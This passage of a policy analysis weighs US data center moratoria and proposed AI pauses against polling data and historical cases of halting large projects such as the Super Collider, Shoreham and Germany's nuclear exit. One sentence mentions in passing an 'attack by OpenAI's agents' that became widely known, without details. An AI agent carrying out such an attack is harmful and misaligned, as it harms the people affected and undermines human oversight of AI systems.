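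| Maine's moratorium bill | New data centers | Vetoed by the governor |
| Abbott's moratorium in Texas | New data centers | Lifted after two months |
| Hinojosa's moratorium in Texas | New data centers | Campaign promise |
| Sanders–Ocasio-Cortez bill | New data centers nationwide | Introduced |
| Sanders–Casar bill | AI development | Introduced |
| Slotkin's pause | AI development, data centers and chip exports | Proposal |

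Every limit that has taken effect restricts construction. The proposals to halt AI are all still proposals.

That is not necessarily because of lock-in. Newly elected Democratic governors in at least nine states campaigned on pausing or restricting data centers, and they have not yet had time to do either. In Congress, Pallone and McGovern are in line to lead their committees if the usual practice holds, which would help a bill reach the House floor. But Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chaired Energy and Commerce in 2026, remains firmly against a pause, according to *Top House Republican stands firm against data center bans* (Patteson and Merino, 2026). President Trump has said that communities opposed to data centers "want to end up being backwards and poor". Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

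A federal moratorium is therefore unlikely before January 2029, even if the buildout has not constrained any politicians. Governors who campaigned against data centers will provide an earlier test of the lock-in claim. It would gain support if several drop their plans after meeting with utilities, unions and county treasurers. Limits that survive a year or two would weaken it, at least for construction.

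### Do opponents of data centers want to halt AI?

Krueger thinks elections do change policy. He argues that the midterms were about more than power bills and data centers, and that voters want a pause on AI development itself. He cites polls from September and October 2026 in which people across the political spectrum favored a pause. He writes that most Americans, including 70 percent of Democrats, would even support American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts. Krueger is not neutral, since he runs Evitable, a nonprofit that warns the public about AI, but other people conducted the polls.

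The polls support his view better than the ballot measures do, because the polls are about AI. But answering a poll has no consequences for the respondent. A person who favors a pause in a telephone survey has not heard an employer, a pension fund or a president explain what it would do to the economy, which they would hear often during a real debate.

The contrary reading is that people object to the local effects of data centers. Opponents in the Gallup poll cited water use (18 percent), energy use (18 percent) and higher utility bills (15 percent). A developer can address these with closed cooling systems, its own power supply and a contract that protects other utility customers. In the industry's Ohio poll, promises of local benefits reversed opinion. Companies have started to respond. Liu and colleagues report that Amazon has stopped circulating nondisclosure agreements about planned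 projects, and an economist they interviewed expects developers to offer more visible gifts, such as a new school or ballpark.

Annenberg's two surveys offer the most useful test of whether growing fear of AI is driving opposition to data centers, because they asked about both. Opposition to local data centers rose from 49 to 61 percent between the surveys, but views of AI held steady, with 39 percent expecting its effect on the country to be negative and 18 percent positive. The share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI also held steady, at 68 percent. This suggests that growing fear of AI did not cause the rise in opposition.

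That counts against Krueger's reading, but not decisively. Many people distrusted AI before anyone proposed a data center near them, and a local fight may have given them their first chance to act on that distrust. Age differences also suggest that the opposition isn't purely about bills and property. Opposition to local data centers was highest among people under 30, at 70 percent, and lowest among those 65 and older, at 57 percent, even though older people are more likely to own a home and pay its electricity bill. Younger people may be worried about their jobs or the climate.

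Annenberg's second survey also came before September, when Amodei called for a slower pace and the attack by OpenAI's agents became widely known. Opinion about AI may have changed since then.

Separate totals can't settle how far the two groups overlap. If a share *p* of people oppose local data centers and a share *q* want more regulation of AI, the share who hold both views must be at least *p* + *q* − 1 and at most the smaller of *p* and *q*. With Annenberg's figures, the minimum is

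0.61 + 0.68 − 1 = 0.29

and the maximum is 0.61. So anywhere from just under half to all of the opponents of data centers could also want more regulation. If the two views were unrelated, the figure would be 68 percent, the same as in the rest of the population. And wanting more regulation is a long way from wanting a halt.

A pollster could also ask the same people whether they would accept a nearby data center if it raised nobody's bills, used little water and made no noise, and whether they would support a ban on training more capable models if every data center stayed open. People who would reject the data center but support the ban are Krueger's voters. Those who would accept the data center and oppose the ban want a better deal from the developer, and a moratorium that ends in a good contract would satisfy them.

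Politicians can join the two causes even if voters keep them apart. Sanders defends the construction moratorium partly with arguments about AI itself, such as its effects on children's mental health and the existential threats it may pose. Slotkin's proposal combines a halt with a moratorium. A voter angry about a substation could help elect a candidate who wants to stop the training of new models, giving that candidate a mandate of sorts. But negotiators could also separate the two measures. Construction limits have a much larger organized following, so a Congress looking for a compromise could give towns their protections and leave AI development alone.

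### Where blocked projects go

Developers whose projects are blocked can try a neighboring town. Superior, Wisconsin, passed a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota, and Harpersville acted after developers had approached the towns around it. Both places evidently expect a developer that fails in one town to try another. As more towns refuse data centers, developers look to remote sites or to states with more supportive governors.

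In nine months, opponents stopped a significant amount of data center capacity, equal to between 7 and 29 percent of the new demand that forecasters expected by 2030. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $8.2 billion for a 200-megawatt campus comes to $41 million per megawatt. At that price, the $260 billion in cancellations that Heatmap counted would have paid for about 6.3 gigawatts, or about 19 gigawatts if the announced sums leave out computing equipment, which makes up two thirds of the cost. Forecasters expected 65 to 90 gigawatts of new demand. The canceled capacity includes projects that moved elsewhere.

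Some of the rest may go abroad. China, which Gottheimer warned about, is the least likely destination, since American companies would sooner build in an allied country with spare power. Washington could still forbid an American company to train new models at its data centers in Canada or the Persian Gulf. Enforcement would be harder there, because inspectors would need permission from the host government, which might prefer to keep the business. A domestic moratorium that pushed a lot of computing overseas would therefore weaken a later national halt and increase the need for an international one.

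Blocking new data centers can also raise the value of those that exist, and with it the loss that a later halt would cause. Suppose opposition leaves the country with 10 percent less computing than it would otherwise have had. With *e* as before, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1 percent, total income from computing changes by a factor of

0.9^(1 − 1/*e*)

If *e* is 2, income falls by about 5 percent, so owners would lose less from a halt. If *e* is 0.5, because customers can't easily do without computing, prices rise enough to increase total income by 11 percent. The country would then have fewer data centers, but their owners would be richer and have more reason to resist a halt. A moratorium reduces lock-in only if customers are fairly sensitive to price, or if it lasts long enough for the existing chips to wear out and stops owners from replacing them. None of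 the state moratoria meets the second condition.

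## What happened when governments stopped other large projects?

Governments have often tried to stop expensive projects, including some that were nearly finished or already running. In five well-documented cases, a canal in the South and a wind farm off Rhode Island survived, but a particle accelerator in Texas, a nuclear plant on Long Island, and Germany's nuclear and coal plants did not.

| Project | Money already spent | Share built | Who decided | Payment to those who lost |
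|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Collider, stopped in 1993 | About $2bn | Under 20% | Congress | Severance, contract settlements, and cash and property for Texas |
| Tennessee–Tombigbee Waterway, finished in 1984 | About $1.1bn by 1981 | 53% in 1981 | Congress | None needed |
| Shoreham nuclear plant, given up in 1989 | $5.6bn | 100% | New York State and the utility | Higher electricity rates |
| German nuclear plants, last closed in 2023 | Mostly recovered | 100% | Parliament | €2.4bn |
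| German coal plants, closing by 2038 | Mostly recovered | 100% | Parliament | €4.35bn for lignite, auctions for hard coal |
| Revolution Wind, stopped and restarted in 2025 | About $5bn spent or committed | 80% | The Interior Department, then a federal court | None |

### A collider less than a fifth built

The Superconducting Super Collider was meant to be the world's most powerful particle accelerator, with a ring of magnets in a 54-mile tunnel south of Dallas. Los Angeles Times' *Costly Super Collider Angers Panel* (1991) reported that the project might have developed "an all-but-unstoppable momentum", with 1,100 workers and 8,500 contracts in 43 states before anybody had broken ground. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, predicted in *Federal Research* (1992) that continued funding would become more likely as the investment grew, even if costs rose. Congress canceled the project eighteen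 months later.

By then the Superconducting Super Collider project had spent about $2 billion, including $279 million from Texas. Rezendes (1993), in *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*, told a House subcommittee that over 80 percent of the work remained. The estimated total had risen from $5.9 billion in 1989 to between $11 billion and $13 billion, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Summary Audit Report on Lessons Learned from the Superconducting Super Collider Project* (1996). Finishing would therefore have cost at least $9 billion more.

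Self-fulfilling expectations hurt the collider, though they usually help big projects. The Energy Department was counting on foreign governments, above all Japan, for part of the cost. Japan waited to see whether Congress firmly supported the collider, while members of Congress wanted to see foreign money first. Their support fell when none of the seven countries that were asked contributed any cash.

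President Clinton's administration tried to save the collider by building it more slowly, which lowered the annual cost but added at least $1.6 billion to the total. Rezendes also cited an analysis by the collider's own laboratory, which found that the project might never be finished if federal funding were capped at $550 million a year, because overhead and inflation would use up most of the money.

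The House had voted 232 to 181 to end the collider's funding in 1992, but the Senate kept the project alive. In June 1993 the House voted again to end it, this time by 280 to 150. *A senate victory would turn the tide after house defeat* reports that most of the members who had switched sides told the journal *Science* that they still approved of the collider and were voting against the deficit. In October the House insisted on ending the funding, by 282 to 143, and the Senate gave way. The American Institute of Physics account *Looking Back* (1993) stresses the newly elected members, who voted 81 to 32 against the collider in the key House vote, but the collider would have lost by a wide margin even without their votes.

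The 8,500 contracts did not save the Superconducting Super Collider, probably because they were so small. They were worth a little over $100 million in total, or about $12,000 each, and most of the project's jobs were in Texas. The space station had similar cost problems but survived in the House by one vote in June 1993. AIP attributes the different outcomes partly to the station's jobs, which were more numerous and more widely spread.

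Stopping the Superconducting Super Collider cost much less than finishing it would have. In March 1994 the Energy Department estimated the cost of stopping at $568 million, not counting any settlement with Texas, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1994). That included $173 million to close out subcontracts and $78 million for severance. Eligible workers got 60 days' pay, another $15,000 and continued health insurance. The department let only two of 1,278 subcontracts run to completion. One of them needed another $544,000 of work, less than the roughly $632,000 it would have cost to cancel.

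American Banker's *Texas to get $720 million from U.S. under settlement accord for collider* reports that Texas claimed $539 million and accepted a package nominally worth $720 million. Of that, $510 million was land, buildings and equipment bought for an accelerator that would never be finished. The remaining $210 million, in cash and a grant, was 39 percent of the claim. Including the cash and grant, stopping the project cost about $0.8 billion.

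### A canal that survived by two votes

The Tennessee–Tombigbee Waterway, which gives barges on the Tennessee River a shorter route to the Gulf of Mexico, was much further along than the collider when Congress considered stopping it. In May 1981 it was 53 percent complete, and about $1.1 billion of an expected $1.96 billion had gone into it, according to GAO's *To Continue Or Halt The Tenn-Tom Waterway?* (1981). Halting it would have saved a little over $600 million, or 31 percent of the total cost, compared with the roughly 75 percent saved by canceling the collider.

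That November, Senator Sasser of Tennessee joined Senator Denton in arguing that stopping so late would waste the money already invested. An amendment to remove the next year's $189 million failed in the Senate by 46 votes to 48, according to *Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway* (1981), a scorecard from the League of Conservation Voters (LCV), which opposed the canal. A similar amendment had failed in the House by 198 to 208 (LCV, *Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway (1981)*, 1981). If two senators had switched sides, the Senate would have voted to stop a project that was more than half built.

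We can't tell how many votes the sunk-cost argument won, because the canal had other advantages. Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway* gives much of the credit to powerful southern members of Congress, including Senator John Stennis of Mississippi, who had already defeated President Carter's attempt to cancel the canal. Environmental groups, railroads that stood to lose freight, and members of Congress from other regions opposed them. Local governments had also made plans around the canal. The Port of Mobile was spending $140 million on an expansion, partly to handle the expected traffic.

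The canal's supporters also had an argument that did not depend on sunk costs. In 1976 the Army Corps of Engineers, which was building the canal, put its benefits at 1.08 times its costs, which barely justified starting. By 1981 the Corps could compare the remaining benefits with only the remaining costs, and that ratio was 3 to 1. This is the right comparison for deciding whether to finish a project, but it is reliable only if the forecast of benefits is accurate.

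The forecast was poor. GAO checked 17 of the largest shipments that were supposed to be moving by other routes already and to switch to the canal when it opened. Nine of them, which accounted for 77 percent of the benefits GAO checked, did not exist. The Corps expected 27 million tons of cargo in the first year, but traffic peaked at only about 8 million. If benefits had fallen in proportion to tonnage, the ratio for the remaining money would have been

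3 × 8/27 ≈ 0.9

so even the second half of the canal would not quite have been worth building. This is a crude estimate, since some of the benefits did not come from barges. But it suggests that an inflated forecast can protect a half-built project as well as sunk costs can, and it does so in a way that looks like sound economics. Utilities' forecasts of data center demand could do the same for half-built power plants.

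Finishing the canal also created a reason to build more. GAO warned that the extra barges would cause a bottleneck farther south, and that removing it would cost $960 million including inflation.

### A reactor that never opened

Opponents on Long Island stopped a nuclear plant that was already complete. When the Long Island Lighting Company chose the final size of its Shoreham plant in 1969, it expected the plant to cost $217 million. The plant cost $5.6 billion, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996). About $2 billion of that went to borrowing costs during the long delays.

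Federal regulators would not license the plant without an emergency evacuation plan, and in 1983 Suffolk County withdrew from the planning. LILCO ran low-power tests in 1985, although even these would make the plant radioactive and harder to dismantle. Its managers thought that a full license was likely and that waiting would only add to the cost. The Chernobyl accident the following year made local people more afraid of the plant. In 1989 LILCO agreed with the state never to run the plant, and the full license that federal regulators granted that April did not change this.

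The Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening* reports that Governor Mario Cuomo said of the first version of the deal, in 1988, "We have gotten everything we wanted". The state's utility commission had made shareholders absorb $1.4 billion because of management errors, which left electricity customers to pay $4.2 billion, or three quarters of the cost. The settlement let LILCO raise its rates so that it could recover financially. In 1994 the average household paid an extra $424 for a plant that had never supplied it with power.

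Closing the plant cost nearly $1 billion more, including $418 million in taxes and similar payments. These payments softened the loss for local governments that had been counting on the plant's taxes, but customers again paid for them. Newsday reported that the last of the debt from the state authority's 1998 takeover of LILCO, which included Shoreham's debt, was due to be paid off in 2026. LIPA's *Statement of Shoreham Property Tax (SPT) Settlement Factors (Surcharge Factors)* (2025) shows that Suffolk County customers also still pay a 2.2248 percent surcharge from a settlement over the plant's property taxes, which adds $4.45 to a $200 bill.

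Shoreham was unusual because it was finished, but utilities canceled about 120 other American reactors, nearly half of those they had ordered. Most of the cancellations came in the 1970s and 1980s, when demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected and interest rates and safety requirements raised costs. In January 1984 an Indiana utility abandoned its half-built Marble Hill plant after spending $2.5 billion, even though the nuclear executive whom Arkes and Blumer quoted had said that nobody sensible would abort a $2.5 billion construction project.

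Companies made most of these decisions because they no longer expected to make money, so they are weak evidence of what governments are willing to do. The executive was also partly right. Nearly all the reactors that had opened kept running, even though no company began building a new one between 1977 and 2013, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. The industry stopped growing long before anyone seriously tried to close it. A data center moratorium could similarly leave existing sites in place for decades.

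### How Germany paid its power companies

Germany closed nuclear reactors that were running and profitable. A 2002 law limited how much more electricity each reactor could produce before it had to shut. In late 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years, but it reversed itself within months of the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. Parliament closed eight of the 17 reactors immediately and set closing dates for the rest. The last three shut in April 2023.

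The owners sued, and in December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law. It held that the state had not expropriated the companies, because it had restricted how they used their property without taking it for itself. Parliament could also withdraw the extra 12 years without paying for them. But the court required a remedy for two narrower losses:

- Vattenfall and RWE could no longer produce all the electricity that the 2002 law had promised them.
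- Some companies had invested in their reactors between October 2010 and March 2011, when the government was telling them they could run for longer.

The same court rejected parliament's first remedy in 2020. In 2021 the government settled for €2.4 billion, about 95 percent of it for Vattenfall and RWE. Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, also dropped an international arbitration case in which it had sought more than €4 billion. The settlement was about a tenth of the €24 billion that the nuclear companies had paid the state in 2017 to take over storage of their waste.

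The second of the two losses is more relevant to AI. The court gave owners nothing for the future profits they had hoped for, but it protected money that the government had encouraged them to spend, even though that encouragement had lasted only five months. American courts don't follow German law, but AI companies could make a similar argument under the *Penn Central* test, and the US government has encouraged them for much longer.

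Germany agreed in advance to compensate companies for ending coal power. A 2020 law requires coal power to end by 2038. The government promised €4.35 billion to companies that burn lignite, a soft brown coal, including €2.6 billion for RWE. Environmental groups objected that carbon prices would have closed many of the plants anyway, so the state was compensating companies for profits they would never have earned. The European Commission investigated before approving RWE's share in 2023.

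Owners of hard coal plants competed for compensation by bidding the payment they would accept to close. The government took the lowest bids first, adjusted for how much carbon each plant emitted. The maximum payment fell over time, and eventually the government could close the remaining plants without paying, so owners had little reason to hold out for a better offer. In the first auction, owners of 4.8 gigawatts of plants accepted €317 million, or about €66,000 per megawatt, compared with a maximum of €165,000.

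One of the winners was Vattenfall's Moorburg plant in Hamburg, which opened in 2015 and cost about €3 billion. At the average price, Vattenfall would have received about €106 million for the plant's 1,600 megawatts, less than 4 percent of what it cost. The company was willing to close the plant so soon because it no longer expected to earn much from it. A government could buy out AI chips as cheaply after a crash, but not while customers are competing for them.

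The federal government also promised coal regions up to €40 billion for new infrastructure, research centers and other projects, about nine times what it promised the lignite companies. Older miners and plant workers could get payments until they retired. Most of the money promised to make the coal exit politically acceptable was therefore for supporting regions and workers, which no constitutional court had ordered.

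### A wind farm stopped by order

Revolution Wind, a 65-turbine wind farm for Rhode Island and Connecticut, was about 80 percent complete when the Interior Department ordered construction to stop on August 22, 2025. The department cited national security and possible interference with other uses of the sea. The federal government had approved the project two years earlier. Its owners, the Danish company Ørsted and the developer Skyborn, said they had spent or committed about $5 billion and that cancellation would cost them over $1 billion more.

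The wind farm's owners sued, and so did the two states, which were counting on its electricity. Building trades unions protested, and the region's grid operator warned that delay would make the power supply less reliable. President Trump was the project's most powerful opponent, though some coastal residents and fishing groups had also opposed it for years.

On September 22 a federal judge in Washington, Royce Lamberth, let construction resume. He found that the government had probably acted arbitrarily because it had not properly explained why it reversed its position. In December the department suspended Revolution Wind again, along with four other offshore wind farms, citing classified national security risks. By early February 2026 judges had let all five continue.

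Revolution Wind was mostly finished, which helped its owners get a preliminary injunction for reasons unrelated to the sunk-cost fallacy. A company seeking one has to show that waiting for a final judgment would cause it irreparable harm. Ørsted was losing more than $2 million a day and risked losing a specialized installation ship that it could not easily replace. A company that had only bought a site would have found it harder to show such harm. But no court awarded the owners damages for the month-long stoppage, which at that rate cost them more than $60 million.

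A president who cited a vague national security concern to order AI companies to stop training could expect the same treatment. The government's case would be stronger if it published its evidence and a law clearly covered AI. Even then, a company in the middle of an expensive training run would have an argument much like Ørsted's.

### On which side does AI fall?

The five cases differ in ways that plausibly affect whether a project survives. How AI compares on these features depends on whether the government wants to stop data center construction or the training of AI models.

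| Feature | Data center moratorium | Ban on training more capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Share already spent | Easier, for sites not yet started | Little protection if the reason is danger |
| Geographic spread of benefits | Harder | Harder |
| Falling demand or rising cost | Harder while demand grows | Harder while demand grows |
| Legal route to compensation | Less important | Weak, so owners have more reason to fight |
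| Organized opponents | Easier | Harder so far |

The share already spent doesn't predict much by itself. The collider was canceled at under 20 percent, while the canal went ahead at 53 percent and the wind farm at 80, but Shoreham and the German reactors were closed even though they were complete. The reason for stopping seems to explain the difference. Congress considered stopping the collider and the canal mainly to save money, and there is less to save as a project nears completion. Opponents of Shoreham and Germany's reactors mainly feared an accident, which can happen only once a reactor is finished.

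A halt to AI would resemble the reactor closures more than the collider. If the government believes that more capable models are dangerous, finished data centers make the danger more urgent. Their owners can still cite what they would lose, but they can't argue that the project is nearly done, because AI development has no completion date. A moratorium is closer to the collider case for sites that are only planned, and closer to Revolution Wind for sites under construction.

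AI's benefits are spread much more widely than the collider's were, which makes AI look more like the space station. Data centers are being built in many states, and their suppliers and shareholders are everywhere. But the number of states that benefit can be a misleading measure of support. The collider had thousands of tiny contracts, and an index fund holder with a small stake in AI may care about it as little as a university with a $12,000 contract cared about the collider. The people who live near data centers are also spread widely, and many of them want the construction to stop.

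Compared with these projects, the biggest obstacle to stopping AI is the demand for it. The collider's cost had doubled, Shoreham's had risen more than twentyfold, American utilities canceled reactors when demand fell short of their expectations, and German coal was losing money. AI companies report more demand than they can meet. Although their costs are also rising, their customers and investors are still willing to pay, which a crash could change.

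Compensation can make a stop easier, though its effect is hard to separate from other causes. Texas settled without a lawsuit, LILCO gave up its reactor in return for higher rates, and Germany's nuclear companies dropped their cases. In the United States, a ban on training would probably give most owners no right to payment. That would save the Treasury money but leave companies with nothing to gain by cooperating. Congress could offer payment anyway, perhaps through an auction with falling prices like Germany's, and limit it to equipment bought before a set date.

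Organized opposition existed in every case, so it can't by itself explain why some projects survived. It mattered most where opponents controlled something the project needed. Suffolk County could withhold its help with an evacuation plan, and the House could withhold money. Opponents of data centers often have such power through zoning and permits. People who want to halt AI itself have support in polls and from some members of Congress and a growing number of researchers, but county boards have no authority over whether a model is trained.

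The cases also suggest that a president acting alone is in a weak position to stop a project. Carter failed to cancel the canal, and courts overruled the Trump administration on the wind farms. The stops that lasted were based on legislation or an agreement with the owner.

### Why AI may be different

Five cases are too few to establish any of these patterns, and they are not a random sample. They are well known because they were expensive and dramatic. The sample omits projects so well protected that no one tried to stop them, which makes stopping look easier than it is. It also omits small projects that officials dropped early without much argument, which has the opposite effect. A better study would take a full list, such as every reactor ordered in the United States, and check whether cancellation became less likely as spending rose, after allowing for changes in cost and demand.

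Most of the cases also involve either single projects or industries that had stopped growing. The collider had one main site and one main funder, so Congress could end it by cutting a budget line, but many companies are funding AI with their own money. The four largest hyperscalers together spend about as much in a day as the federal government and Texas spent on the collider in total, or in two days after adjusting for inflation.

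Germany's nuclear exit took more than 20 years from the first law to the last closure, and Shoreham's opponents needed about six years to stop the plant after the county withdrew from evacuation planning. In that time, owners could earn money from their plants or negotiate, and towns could adjust. Someone who believes dangerous AI is a year or two away would want a much faster halt, which would leave owners and towns much less time.

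None of the five was a growing sector caught in international rivalry. The collider came closest, because European physicists were planning a competing machine, the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Congress stopped the American project anyway, and in 2012 the European one found the Higgs boson, a particle the Texas collider might well have found first. The United States lost prestige but little else. If it alone stopped AI development, its leaders would fear losing military and economic power as well. Congress also saved its $9 billion no matter what the Europeans built, whereas a halt meant to prevent dangerous AI would fail if the work moved abroad.

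The American supersonic airliner is a closer test of how rivalry affects such decisions. Congress stopped paying for it in 1971, while Britain and France were building Concorde and the Soviet Union was already flying a competitor. Supporters warned that the country would lose its lead in aviation, but the foreign planes failed commercially. Even if Congress had been wrong about the economics, a foreign airliner faster than Boeing's would not have threatened anyone's security.
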